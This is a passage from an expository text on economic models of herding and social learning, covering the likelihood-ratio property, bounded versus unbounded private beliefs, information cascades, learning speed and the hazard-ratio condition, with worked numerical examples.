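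Suppose the signals are the same normal ones as before, and the three states have probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. An investor buys unless fair valuation (state 2) is more likely than not, so they buy when their signal is below about 0.9 or above about 3.1. Investors buy with probability 0.48 in state 1, 0.28 in state 2 and 0.48 in state 3. No ordering of the two actions gives them the MLRP. Not buying would have to be the higher action because it is evidence for state 2 over state 1, but also the lower action because it is evidence for state 2 over state 3.

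As a result, observers miss much of what buyers know. Every buyer has strong evidence about the direction of the mispricing, with odds of at least 8.7 to 1 between undervalued and overvalued. Someone who sees the purchase lowers the probability of fair valuation from 0.50 to 0.36 but still thinks the other two states equally likely. The private signals are as informative as in the earlier example, so the whole difference comes from what investors want.

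Athey's converse covers decision problems in which the set of available actions can vary. Quah and Strulovici point out that single crossing is necessary only if an agent may have to choose from any subset of the actions. They give the example of a firm that chooses its capacity before it knows demand. Suppose the price is 1, each unit of capacity costs 0.1, and the unit cost of production is 0.2 when demand is 10 and 0.85 when demand is 12.

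| Capacity | Profit if demand is 10 | Profit if demand is 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 6 | −0.2 |

If the firm must choose between capacities of 5 and 20, it prefers 20 when demand is low and 5 when demand is high, so its preferences aren't single-crossing. But if it can choose any capacity, it chooses 10 when demand is low and 12 when demand is high, so the best action still rises with the state.

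Quah and Strulovici weaken single crossing to the interval dominance order, which restricts the comparison of two actions only where the higher one is at least as good as every action between them. A shift towards higher states in the likelihood-ratio sense still never lowers the best action, so the cut-off theorem still holds. Single crossing is therefore sufficient but not necessary when all agents choose from the same fixed menu, as in most herding models. Chen relaxes it differently, requiring each action to be best on an interval of states, to study how crowds behave in the long run.

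### Comparing histories

The same reasoning shows how an agent's choice depends on earlier agents' actions. One belief is higher than another in the likelihood-ratio order if, for every pair of states, it gives at least as high odds on the higher state. Suppose two histories differ only in the last action. The public odds before that action were the same, and the higher action multiplies them by a larger likelihood ratio, so the public belief is higher after the higher action.

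In turn, when the public belief rises in this order, the next agent's action at any given signal never falls. Krishnamurthy and Hoiles (2015), in *Online Reputation and Polling Systems*, prove this for any agent whose gain from a higher action rises with the state. This part of their theorem doesn't need the MLRP for the agent's own signal. The proof repeats the cut-off argument, with the odds in the public belief replacing the signal's likelihood ratios.

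In the three-state example, the second agent's cut-offs depend as follows on the first agent's action.

| First action | Public belief in states 1, 2, 3 | Second agent leaves low at | Second agent moves to high at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None seen | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| Low | 0.65, 0.29, 0.06 | 2.31 | 4.03 |
| Middle | 0.28, 0.44, 0.28 | 1.04 | 2.96 |
| High | 0.06, 0.29, 0.65 | −0.03 | 1.69 |

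Both cut-offs fall as the first action rises from low to middle to high, so in every state the second agent becomes more likely to choose at least the middle action and more likely to choose the high one.

Histories that differ in other ways need not be ordered. Seeing a middle action raises the odds of state 2 against state 1 and lowers the odds of state 3 against state 2. Compared with having no history, it therefore lowers the cut-off between low and middle and raises the cut-off between middle and high. An agent with a signal of 1.2 would choose low with no history and middle after seeing a middle action. An agent with a signal of 2.7 would switch from high to middle. So a middle action can push a later agent up or down, depending on the agent's signal.

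This can't happen when there are only two states, because any two beliefs can be ranked by the odds of one state against the other. *Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) points out that the likelihood-ratio order ranks every pair of beliefs when there are two states, but only some pairs when there are more.

The order of actions also matters. In the example, the public belief in states 1, 2 and 3 is 0.05, 0.37 and 0.58 after a low action and then a high one, and 0.58, 0.37 and 0.05 after a high action and then a low one. The second agent weighs its signal against the first action, so it needs strong evidence to choose the opposite extreme. After a low first action, it needs a signal above 4.03 to choose high, and such signals are 124 times as probable in state 3 as in state 1. A high action by the first agent is only 10.4 times as probable in state 3 as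 in state 1.

If two observers hold ordered beliefs and receive the same signal, their beliefs stay ordered, because each multiplies the odds by the same likelihood ratios. But the same action is different evidence after different histories, because the cut-offs differ. So when the next agent takes the same action after two histories, it is not obvious that the history with the higher belief before the action still has the higher belief after it.

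### Working back from behaviour

Bhatt considers the reverse problem. An analyst knows the prior and how often a decision maker takes each action in each state, but not the payoffs or the signals. Bhatt proves that, with finitely many states and at least as many actions, single-crossing preferences and signals with the MLRP can explain the decision maker's behavior exactly when the action frequencies themselves have the MLRP.

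The inheritance result above gives one direction. For the other, Bhatt uses the observed action frequencies to construct signals that explain them. Each signal recommends an action and, in each state, arrives as often as the analyst observes that action. The signals then have the MLRP because the frequencies do.

It is harder to find payoffs that make following every recommendation optimal. Bhatt finds the state in which each action is most frequent. Under the MLRP these states rise with the action, and Bhatt uses them as the points where the preference between neighbouring actions flips. The remaining conditions on the payoffs are linear inequalities, which always have a solution under the MLRP. With more than three states, the construction needs extra inequalities, because the sum of two single-crossing gains can cross zero more than once.

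With two states and two actions, the MLRP only requires the low action to be more frequent in the low state than in the high state. If action frequencies satisfy it, the decision maker's preferences must be single-crossing, because no other preferences could explain them.

The frequencies in the three-action table pass Bhatt's test, while those of Chen's investors fail it. A failure means that the signals lack the MLRP, the preferences aren't single-crossing, or both. Chen's investors have signals with the MLRP and preferences that aren't single-crossing. But the same frequencies, 0.48, 0.28 and 0.48, could come from investors with single-crossing preferences and a poorer signal that lacks the MLRP. Suppose that buying earns 1 when the asset is undervalued, loses 0.5 when it is fairly valued, and loses 0.05 when it is overvalued, and that the only signal is a tip to buy or not to buy. The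 tip to buy arrives with those frequencies, so it can't distinguish undervalued from overvalued assets. Following the tip is then optimal. Bhatt notes that single crossing has little testable content on its own, and that most of the content comes from combining it with the MLRP.

The test also assumes a fixed prior. When agents act in sequence, the prior is the public belief, which changes with almost every action, so an analyst would have to compare people who had seen the same history.

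## With two possible states, when does the crowd end up right?

Under the MLRP, an agent's action is evidence about the state whenever it depends on the signal, yet the crowd in the opening example still settled on the wrong action one time in five. Smith and Sørensen showed that whether a crowd learns depends on the strongest signals anyone might receive. Their theorem assumes two states, finitely many actions, signals that never prove the state outright, and agents who all have the same preferences, because a crowd with mixed preferences can get stuck for other reasons.

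Private beliefs are unbounded if some signals, however rare, would make an agent almost certain of the high state, and others almost certain of the low state. They are bounded if the likelihood ratio of every signal lies between two fixed positive numbers. With unbounded beliefs, agents settle on the right action with probability 1. With bounded beliefs, they settle on a wrong action with positive probability, unless the prior favours the right action so strongly that everyone takes it from the start.

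| Signals | Likelihood ratio, high to low | Private beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Match the state with probability 2/3 | 0.5 or 2 | bounded |
| Double exponential around 0 or 1 | 0.37 to 2.72 | bounded |
| Cauchy around 0 or 1 | 0.38 to 2.62 | bounded |
| Normal around 0 or 1, variance 1 | any positive number | unbounded |
| On the interval from 0 to 1, density 2s if high and 2 − 2s if low | any positive number | unbounded |

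All five families have the MLRP (the Cauchy family once its signals are relabelled), so the property does not determine whether a crowd learns. The range of the signals does not determine this either. A Cauchy signal can be any number but never multiplies the odds by more than 2.62, while a signal between 0 and 1 can be almost conclusive.

### The public odds converge

Suppose the state is high, and let x be the public odds on the low state against the high one. These are the odds against the truth. After an action a, Bayes' rule changes them to

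x × P(a|low) / P(a|high).

The expected value of the new odds is the sum of their possible values, each weighted by P(a|high), the true probability of the action. The factor P(a|high) cancels, which leaves x times the sum of P(a|low) over all actions. That sum is 1, so the expected value is x. The odds against the truth are therefore a martingale. In the opening example, they start at 1 and end at 1/4 with probability 4/5 or at 4 with probability 1/5, so their expected value is still 1.

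Given the true state, the public's odds against it are a martingale that can't go below zero, so with probability 1 they converge to a finite limit. The public therefore never becomes certain of the wrong state. If the odds start even, the probability that they end up at 100 to 1 or more against the truth is at most 1/100, since otherwise their average would exceed its starting value of 1.

### The limit must be stationary

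The next step is to show that the odds cannot settle while actions still depend on signals. At any public belief where agents use at least two actions, they take the lowest one exactly when their signal falls below some cut-off. By the result in the previous section, that action is at least as probable in the low state as in the high one.

The two probabilities can't be equal if signals carry any information. Under the MLRP, the likelihood ratios below the cut-off are no larger than those above it, and they average 1 over all signals. If the probabilities were equal, the ratios on each side would also average 1, so every signal would have a ratio of 1. So the lowest action is always more probable in the low state, and seeing it raises x.

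Suppose x converged to a value at which agents still used two actions. Near that value, the lowest action would keep occurring with at least some fixed probability, and each occurrence would raise x by at least some fixed percentage. These repeated jumps would prevent x from converging, so the limit must be a stationary belief. Ali (2018), in *On the role of responsiveness in rational herds*, gives a similar short proof for smoothly distributed signals.

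### Where the stationary beliefs are

With finitely many actions, an action that is best for someone certain of the state is also best for someone nearly certain of it. If private beliefs are unbounded, then whenever the public belief is short of certainty, a high enough signal leads an agent to the highest action and a low enough signal to the lowest. No such public belief is therefore stationary, so the odds against the truth must go to zero or to infinity. The martingale argument rules out infinity, so the public belief converges to the truth.

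If private beliefs are bounded, some public beliefs short of certainty are stationary. Smith and Sørensen use signals between 0 and 1 that are uniformly distributed in the high state and have density 3/2 − s in the low state, so the likelihood ratio of high to low runs from 2/3 to 2. Agents choose between two actions and get a payoff of 1 for matching the state. Let x be the public odds of low to high. When x falls to 2/3, even the lowest signal only brings an agent back to even odds, so the high action is optimal whatever the signal. The same is true of the low action when x reaches 2. Between these values actions depend on signals, so starting from x = 1 the odds must converge to 2/3 or to 2.

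The martingale gives the probability of each ending without any need to follow individual histories. If the state is high and the crowd herds on the high action with probability π, then

π × 2/3 + (1 − π) × 2 = 1,

so π is 3/4, and the crowd goes wrong with probability 1/4. Running the same calculation for the low state, with the odds turned upside down, gives a wrong herd with probability 1/2. Averaged over the two states, the crowd is right with probability 0.625, while a person acting alone is right with probability 0.5625.

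The general proof has the same form. With bounded beliefs, x stays bounded, so the average of its limit equals its starting value. If the crowd always ended on the right action, the limit would always lie below the starting value, so its average couldn't equal that value. When there are more than two actions, some failures may be herds on a compromise that is best in neither state.

Beliefs can also be unbounded on one side only. Suppose the signal is a waiting time with mean 1 in the low state and mean 2 in the high state. A long wait can be arbitrarily strong evidence for the high state, but even the shortest wait only halves the odds on it. The first agent chooses high after a wait of more than 1.39, which has probability 1/2 in the high state and 1/4 in the low state. Seeing that choice moves the odds to 2 to 1 in favour of high, and no wait can then make anyone choose low. The same happens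 if the first high action comes later. In the high state somebody eventually starts this herd, so the crowd always ends up right, but in the low state somebody still starts it with probability 1/2, and everyone after that person is wrong. Ali states the general rule that the crowd is sure to learn a state only if signals can be arbitrarily strong evidence for that state.

### One dissenter can overturn a long herd

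Under Smith and Sørensen's overturning principle, a newcomer who knew only the public history would choose the same action as the last agent, even if that agent had departed from a herd, and however many people had done the opposite before. Any signal that could have led the agent to the action must have produced a belief at which the action was best. The public belief after the action is an average of those possible beliefs. An action that is best at two beliefs is also best at every belief between them, so it is best at the public belief too.

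Suppose signals are normal with variance 1, and their mean is 0 in the low state and 1 in the high state. Suppose also that earlier actions have brought the public odds to 100 to 1 in favour of high. An agent then chooses low only if their signal is below 0.5 − log 100, or about −4.1. The probability of such a signal is 2 in 100,000 in the low state and 1.7 in 10 million in the high state, a ratio of about 120. A single low action therefore moves the odds from 100 to 1 to about 0.8 to 1, leaving the next agent with nearly even odds.

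It follows that a herd must start. At a stationary belief the same action is best after every signal, and since some signals raise the odds and others lower them, the belief lies strictly inside the range where that action is best. Any other action would move the public belief out of this range, so if other actions kept occurring for ever, the belief could not converge. So other actions eventually stop, and from then on everyone does the same thing.

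With unbounded beliefs, the crowd settles on the right action even though each member of the herd would leave it after a strong enough signal. In the normal example, if the state is high, the odds of the low state against the high state are 1 to 100, and a low action would raise them above 1 to 1. By the martingale property, the chance that anyone ever takes the low action is below 1 percent.

### Why the crowd takes so long

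The same numbers look much worse if the state is low. The herd on high will then eventually break, but each person has at first only a 2 in 100,000 chance of breaking it, and that chance shrinks as the herd grows. Each further high action at first multiplies the public odds by about 1.00002. It takes about 500 people to move the odds from 100 to 101, and about two billion to move them to 1,000.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that the wrong herd lasts for two billion people. An unbroken run of that length raises the odds on the high state tenfold, so it must be ten times as probable in the high state as in the low state. Since the run is nearly certain in the high state, its probability in the low state is about one in ten. If the signals themselves were public, about 14 of them would typically be enough to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 on the true state.

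Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017), in *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, showed that for normal signals with these means and variance, the logarithm of the public odds on the true state grows like √(2 log t) after t people. If the signals were public, it would grow like t/2. They also proved that the log odds grow more slowly than linearly in t for every signal distribution. Each confirming action raises the log odds by roughly the probability that the agent would have dissented in the other state, and this probability falls to zero as the public becomes sure.

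Learning from actions can get arbitrarily close to the speed of learning from signals if very strong signals are common enough. With normal signals, the crowd makes its last mistake in finite time with probability 1, but the expected time until then is infinite. Hann-Caruthers and colleagues also showed that, whatever the signals, the probability that the crowd changes its mind many times falls exponentially with the number of changes. Slow learning therefore comes from a few very long runs of the same action rather than frequent switching.

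*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) distinguishes asymptotic learning, in which only finitely many agents choose wrongly, from efficient learning, in which the expected number who do so is finite. In the normal example, learning is asymptotic but not efficient. Unbounded beliefs guarantee asymptotic learning but not efficient learning, as an example by Sørensen showed in 1996.

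Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, found the exact condition for the stricter standard. Call an agent's private belief the probability of the high state given the signal alone, starting from even odds, and let F(q) be the probability, averaged over both states, that this belief is below q. When signals treat the two states symmetrically, learning is efficient if and only if

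∫ dx / F(x), taken from 0 to 1, is finite.

A rough calculation shows where the integral comes from. Suppose the state is low, everyone so far has chosen high, and x, the public odds on low against high, is already small. The next agent chooses low only if their private belief is below about x. In the low state this has probability of about 2F(x), because private beliefs that low arise almost only when the state is low. Each further high action therefore lowers x by a fraction 2F(x), so it takes about dx / (2xF(x)) people to lower x by a small amount dx. By the Bayes argument above, the probability that the run of high actions lasts until the odds are x is proportional to x. Multiplying this probability by the number of people gives the expected number who act wrongly in this stretch. The x cancels, leaving a quantity proportional to dx / F(x), and adding up all the stretches gives the integral.

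The example with signal densities 2s and 2 − 2s is a boundary case. The private belief equals the signal, F(x) = x, and the integral only just diverges. Smith and Sørensen's formulas for this case are simple enough to check by hand. Each high action in an unbroken run adds 2 to the public odds on high, which go 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. If the state is high, everyone chooses correctly from the start with probability 2/π, about 0.64. If it is low, the probability that the first n people all choose wrongly is close to 1/(πn), or about 0.03 for ten people and 0.003 for a hundred. These probabilities have an infinite sum over n, so the expected length of this first mistaken run is infinite.

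Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, express the condition through a tail exponent α, where F(x) behaves like x to the power α near zero. Learning is efficient when α is below 1 and inefficient otherwise. Normal signals have thinner tails than any such power, so learning from them is inefficient. Kavaler (2019), in *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning*, looked for families of crowds in which each crowd has very probably settled on the right action by the same date. Such a date exists if the gap between the two states' belief distributions, measured at the cut-offs along an unbroken run of right actions, never falls below ψ/(k + 1)^ν after k people, with ψ and ν both between 0 and 1.

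Brandl and colleagues also asked whether a planner could speed up learning by choosing what each agent sees of the past and by subsidising one of the actions. For signals with α of 1 or more, they proved that no such policy makes learning efficient on a finite budget. An agent who gets precise information about the past mostly follows it, so the action reveals little about the agent's own signal. An agent with vague information reveals more but errs more often. A subsidy for going against the herd would help, but it has to grow with the public's confidence. At odds of 100 to 1, an agent with a neutral signal would need a subsidy worth 98 percent of the prize for a correct choice.

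The planner rarely has to pay, however, because few people take the subsidised action. Brandl and colleagues show that if the planner can promise unlimited subsidies, the expected payments can be as small as one likes. They also show that a planner who could dictate cut-offs would achieve efficient learning. So having only two actions is not enough to explain the delay. Much of it arises because each agent wants to make the right choice now, and so relies on past actions more than is good for later agents.

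These results make the distinction between bounded and unbounded beliefs matter less in practice than in the theorem. For a crowd of a few thousand people, the normal signals above are practically equivalent to bounded ones. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues say that no one could use data to distinguish a distribution with extremely rare, extremely strong signals from one without them, and they regard the choice as a matter of convenience.

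### Actions that reveal beliefs

The theorem relies on the number of actions being finite, or more precisely on the best action staying the same when a belief near certainty changes slightly. Ali calls a decision problem responsive if every change in belief changes the best action. The problem is responsive for a forecaster who names a probability between 0 and 1 and loses the square of the error, because the best forecast is the belief itself. As with the announced guesses in Banerjee's example, each forecast reveals the signal behind it, so the crowd learns the state even from weak, bounded signals. Lee proved this for the forecasting problem in 1993.

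A continuum of actions does not ensure responsiveness. Ali's example is the same forecasting problem with a floor. Suppose nobody may name a probability below 0.05, and signals match the state with probability 2/3. After six more low signals than high ones, the public odds on high are 1 to 64. Even someone with a high signal then believes the probability of the high state is only about 3 percent and names 0.05, so everyone names 0.05 from then on. If the state is high, this happens with probability 1/64. Floors of this kind are common, since people can't buy or drink a negative amount. Banerjee's model, described earlier, also has a continuum of actions, but an action that is nearly correct earns no more there than one that is far off, so small changes in belief don't change the choice.

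Adding a few actions can make the crowd less accurate. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider forecasts restricted to evenly spaced values, with signals of precision 0.7. If the only options are 0 and 1, the first agent's choice reveals the signal. If 1/2 is also available, it is the closest value to both possible beliefs, 0.3 and 0.7. The first agent therefore names 1/2 whatever the signal, and so does everyone after. The crowd's typical error drops from 0.5 with three options to less than 0.2 with five. But when the precision is only 0.51, even 49 options are no better than three. The error still goes to zero as the number of options grows.

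### Seeing only some of those who came before

Most people see only a few of those who acted before them, so the public belief is no longer common to everyone and the martingale argument doesn't apply. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2011) replaced it with the improvement principle, which compares an agent with one of the people that agent sees. The agent could always copy that person and do equally well. The agent can do better by also using a private signal, unless the signal is never strong enough to justify choosing differently.

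The signals with densities 2s and 2 − 2s show how it works. Let each agent see only the previous agent's action, and suppose that action is wrong with probability e. The best rule is to copy it unless the private signal is strong enough to outweigh it, which again means a cut-off. After a high action the agent switches to low if the signal is below e, and after a low action the agent switches to high if it is above 1 − e. Working through the cases, the agent's own probability of error comes to

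e × (1 − e).

The first agent errs with probability 0.25, the second with 0.19, the third with 0.15, and the hundredth with a little under 0.01. These probabilities shrink roughly like 1/n, so their sum is infinite. This is consistent with Rosenberg and Vieille's finding that the conditions for efficient learning are the same whether agents see all earlier decisions or only the last one.

The argument uses monotonicity twice. First, the MLRP gives the cut-off rule, so an agent gains a definite amount from every signal beyond the cut-off. Second, the follower's error rises with the error of the person followed, because e(1 − e) is increasing for e below 1/2. So if each agent in a chain observes the one before, the upper bound on their error falls at each link. Seeing more people can't hurt an agent, who can ignore them. The general proof must also cover people who are right more often in one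 state than in the other.

Accuracy keeps improving along the chain only if people observe recent predecessors. If everyone saw only the first ten agents, accuracy would stop rising at the eleventh. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that unbounded beliefs are enough for learning when the probability of seeing someone from the recent past goes to 1 as the network grows. The speed of learning depends heavily on how recent the observed people are, and Lobel, Acemoglu and colleagues set out to estimate it in *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks*. In the example, if each agent sees the action of one randomly chosen predecessor instead of the latest, the error falls only like 1/log n, and the millionth person would still be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

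With bounded beliefs, the improvements stop. If signals match the state with probability 2/3 and each agent sees only the previous action, a contrary signal brings the second agent's odds back to even, and nobody ever does better than 2/3. Acemoglu and colleagues show that learning fails in most networks when beliefs are bounded, but succeeds in some random networks. In one such network, the nth agent sees nobody with probability 1/n and otherwise sees all earlier actions. The isolated agents follow their own signals and become ever rarer, but there are infinitely many of them, and over time their choices reveal the state. *Information diffusion in networks through social learning* (Lobel and Sadler, 2015) allows for correlation between whom different people see and introduces a weaker standard of success than full learning. This standard is always met when people's sets of contacts are independent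 and a minimal connectivity condition holds.

### Is it better for the crowd to see more?

Long-run theorems don't determine which network is best for a group of ten or twenty. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, compare networks by how often the last person in line is right. Their simplest case has three people, whose signals match the state with probability 0.9. If the first two act without seeing each other, the third effectively has three signals and is right with probability 0.972. If the second sees the first, the second's action may not reveal their own signal, and the third is right with probability only 0.936.

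A rare conclusive signal reverses the ranking. In the second case, signals are of three kinds.

| Signal | Probability if low | Probability if high |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Good | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Conclusive | 0 | 0.1 |

If the second person can't see the first, the third can't tell whether the second's high action came from a good signal or a conclusive one. But if the second saw the first choose low and still chooses high, the second's signal must have been conclusive, so the third knows the state. The gain is small, from 0.766 to 0.7705, because this case is rare, but it comes from the same overturning that corrects a long herd. Noguchi and colleagues call the two forces the responsiveness effect and the overturning effect.

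To find out which of them dominates, they let a number of "guinea pigs" act on their own signals before everyone else acts after seeing all earlier actions. Each signal is conclusive with probability ε and otherwise ordinary, and an ordinary signal is right with probability p. For p = 2/3, their formulas imply that it is best for everyone to see all earlier actions if ε is above 1/4. If ε is no more than 1/13, it is best for everyone but the last to act alone in any group with an odd number of members. Between these boundaries, the best number of guinea pigs stops growing once the group is large enough. Both boundaries rise with p, because independent choices are worth more when ordinary signals are more accurate.

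These formulas depend on signals that prove the state. In numerical work with smooth distributions and groups of up to nine, Noguchi and colleagues found a similar pattern when very strong signals were common. But when private beliefs were drawn from a truncated normal distribution, full visibility was best only in groups of three with widely spread beliefs, and never in groups of five, seven or nine. The comparison also counts only the last person's accuracy, not what the guinea pigs lose.

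## Can learning stop dead after a few people have acted?

When private evidence is bounded, the public belief converges to a stationary belief short of certainty. In the opening example, it reaches that belief after two matching actions, and a cascade begins. But the belief can also approach a stationary value without ever reaching it. The crowd then herds, perhaps on the wrong action, although a cascade never begins.

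The MLRP doesn't determine which of these outcomes occurs, because with two states every family of signals has it once the signals are suitably relabelled. In each of the following two families, the best signal triples the odds on the high state and the worst cuts them to a third. In the first, signals are binary and match the state with probability 3/4. In the second, the signal s lies between 0 and 1, with density s + 1/2 in the high state and 3/2 − s in the low state. In both, the same action is optimal after every signal once the public odds pass 3 to 1 in either direction. Starting from even odds, the public odds on the high state move as follows if everyone chooses high.

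| High actions in a row | Binary signals | Linear densities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 2.98 |

The third agent is in a cascade when signals are binary, but no agent ever is when the signal densities are linear. In the linear case, after ten high actions the next agent still chooses low if their signal is below 0.0026, which has probability 0.0013 in the high state and 0.0039 in the low state. Each further high action moves the likelihood ratio of the high state to the low state, as inferred from past actions, about three eighths of the remaining distance to 3.

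The linear example comes from *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Information Cascades* (Herrera and Hörner, 2012), which uses a family of linear densities whose informativeness runs from 0 to 1. The densities above have informativeness 1/2. *A Practical Approach to Social Learning* (Ban and Koren, 2020) derives the same family by giving each agent a binary signal whose precision only that agent knows. If precision is uniformly distributed between 1/2 and 3/4, this gives the linear example, so a little private variation in the quality of evidence is enough to remove the cascade.

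That doesn't make the crowd wiser. The public probability of the high state must tend to 1/4 or 3/4, which are odds of 1 to 3 or 3 to 1. If the state is high, the odds against the truth start at 1 and end at 1/3 or 3. Since they are a martingale, the probability π that the crowd ends up right satisfies

π × 1/3 + (1 − π) × 3 = 1,

so π is 3/4 and a wrong herd has probability 1/4. With the binary signals the odds end at 1/9 or 9, and the same calculation gives a wrong herd with probability 1/10. Those signals are better to begin with (a person alone is right with probability 0.75, against 0.625), but the comparison is still a warning against treating the cascade as the worse failure. A crowd that jumps past the boundary stops with more evidence than one that only approaches it.

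### What a high action does to the odds

Let r be the public odds of the high state against the low one, and L(s) the likelihood ratio of signal s, high to low. An agent who earns 1 for matching the state chooses high when r × L(s) exceeds 1, so the cut-off c satisfies r = 1/L(c). A high action shows that the signal was above c, and the new odds are

r × P(s > c | high) / P(s > c | low).

Replacing r by 1/L(c), which is f(c|low)/f(c|high), turns this into

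[f(c|low) / P(s > c | low)] ÷ [f(c|high) / P(s > c | high)].

Each bracket is a hazard, a term from the study of lifetimes. If s were the age at which a machine fails, the hazard at c would be the failure rate at age c among machines that have lasted that long. The hazard ratio is the hazard in the high state divided by the hazard in the low state, so the new odds are the inverse of the hazard ratio at the cut-off.

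A better history lowers the cut-off, so it leads to higher odds after a high action exactly when the hazard ratio increases in the signal. Herrera and Hörner call this condition the increasing hazard ratio property. Without it, when two crowds see the same high action, the one that was more optimistic beforehand can end up less optimistic than the other.

Learning could stop because of two opposing effects. A crowd that already leans towards high starts from better odds, but its members need less private encouragement to choose high, so each high choice is weaker evidence. The MLRP determines the direction of both effects but not their relative size. It does imply that the hazard at any signal is lower in the high state, so the odds after a high action are above 1, which is the overturning principle. This doesn't settle whether the odds also pass the boundary beyond which private signals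 stop affecting choices.

The upper boundary is 1/L, with L evaluated at the lowest signal. When the cut-off c is at that signal, P(s > c) is 1 in both states, so the hazard ratio equals L and its inverse equals the boundary. If the hazard ratio increases with the cut-off, every higher cut-off gives public odds below the boundary after a high action. A high action therefore cannot move the public belief past the boundary from inside it.

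For low actions the same steps give new odds equal to the inverse of the failure ratio,

L(c) × P(s ≤ c | low) / P(s ≤ c | high).

If the failure ratio also increases in the signal, no low action can push the odds below the lower boundary. When both ratios increase and the first agent's choice depends on their signal, every later agent's choice also depends on their own signal. In the linear example, the odds after a high action are r(7 + 3r)/(5r + 1), which rises with r and equals 3 at r = 3, so odds below 3 stay below 3. By symmetry, low actions can't push the odds past the lower boundary.

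### One action can be enough

Herrera and Hörner also found smooth signals with the strict MLRP that do produce cascades. The signal again lies between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 in the high state and

(3/2) × [2(1 − s) − (1 − s)²]

in the low state, which simplifies to (3/2)(1 − s²). The likelihood ratio rises from 2/3 at the bottom without limit towards the top. A signal near 1 almost proves the high state, but no signal cuts the odds on it by more than a third, so everyone chooses high once the odds exceed 3/2.

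When the odds start at 4/3, the cut-off is 1/3. The high action has probability 2/3 in the high state and 14/27 in the low state, so it multiplies the odds by 9/7, to 12/7, which is past the boundary. Other starting points give the same result, because the hazard ratio, (s + 2)/(3s + 3), decreases over the whole range of s.

| Public odds before | Cut-off | Public odds after one high action |
|---|---|---|
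| 1/10 | 0.97 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.84 |
| 4/3 | 0.33 | 1.71 |

The more sceptical the public was, the more confident it becomes when someone chooses high, since only a nearly conclusive signal makes anyone do so against odds of 10 to 1. The first high action always starts a cascade. If the odds start even and the state is low, the martingale argument puts the chance of such a cascade between 0.50 and 0.55, because the odds start at 1 and the first high action raises them to between 1.84 and 2.

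These signals are bounded only on the low side, because the hazard ratio can't fall throughout if the likelihood ratio has a finite maximum. In that case the hazard ratio tends to 1 at the highest signal, while at the lowest it equals a likelihood ratio below 1. Signals bounded on both sides can still violate the condition, but only if their hazard ratio falls over part of the range and rises over another.

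Exponential waiting times are the borderline case between the two kinds of behaviour. Their hazards are constant, so the ratio of the hazards is constant too. With the mean waits of 1 and 2 from the previous section, that ratio is 1/2, so the first high action always brought the odds to exactly 2, the boundary.

*Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism* (Smith, Sørensen and Tian, 2021) gives the mirror image. A professor chooses between a high-brow and a low-brow paper, and a student sees that choice before making their own. Fashion favours one kind, and signals about it have density 2s if it is the high-brow one and 1 if it is not. If the professor's choice depends on the signal at all, a low-brow choice leaves the student with odds of exactly 1 to 2 that fashion favours high-brow, whatever they both believed at first. No signal more than doubles those odds, so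 the student also chooses low-brow.

### Why a finite number of signals always leads to a cascade

Suppose signals are low, medium or high, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in the high state and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the low state, so the medium signal is neutral. At public odds of 0.99, only a high signal leads to a high action, so seeing that action multiplies the odds by 2.5, to 2.48. At odds of 1.01, a medium signal also leads to a high action, so seeing one multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, to 1.62. The public therefore ends up with a much lower belief in the high state, even though the earlier history was slightly more favorable to it.

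This drop occurs at every signal where agents switch from one action to the other, so the hazard ratio rises between neighbouring signals and falls at each signal. Near the upper boundary, which is 2.5 here, the drop leads to a cascade. For any odds between 1 and 2.5, an agent chooses low only after a low signal. Seeing a high action multiplies the odds by 1.6 however close they are to the boundary, so two high actions in a row are enough to cross it.

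More generally, with finitely many signals of bounded strength, a cascade begins at some finite date with probability 1. Finitely many signals can be divided between the actions in only finitely many ways, and each informative division changes the odds by at least some fixed percentage. Since the odds must converge, such changes have to stop. Models with two or three signals are convenient for teaching and experiments, but learning stops abruptly in them because the evidence is discrete.

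### How far must the hazard ratio fall?

Herrera and Hörner state that their condition is both necessary and sufficient. To argue for necessity, they take an interval where the hazard ratio falls and choose the cost of the high action so that both the public belief and the cascade boundary lie inside it. But changing the cost scales the boundary and the odds after a high action by the same factor, so it can't move the odds across the boundary.

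Ban and Koren found that a cascade on the high action can begin, from some public belief, if the hazard ratio at some signal is strictly below the likelihood ratio of the lowest signal. It cannot begin if the hazard ratio is above that level at every signal. A dip in the hazard ratio that stays above that level only upsets the ordering of histories. For a cascade on the low action, the failure ratio must reach the likelihood ratio of the highest signal at some signal.

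Ban and Koren's main example again uses binary signals with privately known precision, now uniform between a minimum and 0.8, so a cascade on the high action starts once the public odds exceed 4. The risk arises when the public odds are just low enough for the weakest low signal to make someone choose low. A high action then reveals a high signal of average precision. If the minimum precision is 0.56, the odds at that point are 1.27, the average precision is 0.68, and the high action raises the odds to only 2.70. The hazard ratio dips there, but no cascade ever occurs. If the minimum is 0.7, the high action raises the odds from 2.33 to 7, and a cascade starts. Ban and Koren calculate that cascades become possible when the minimum precision exceeds about 0.62.

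These signals have a gap in the middle, and Herrera and Hörner assume there is none. Ban and Koren therefore built a second example by mixing in weaker signals that fill the gap. In it, the hazard ratio still dips and there is still no cascade.

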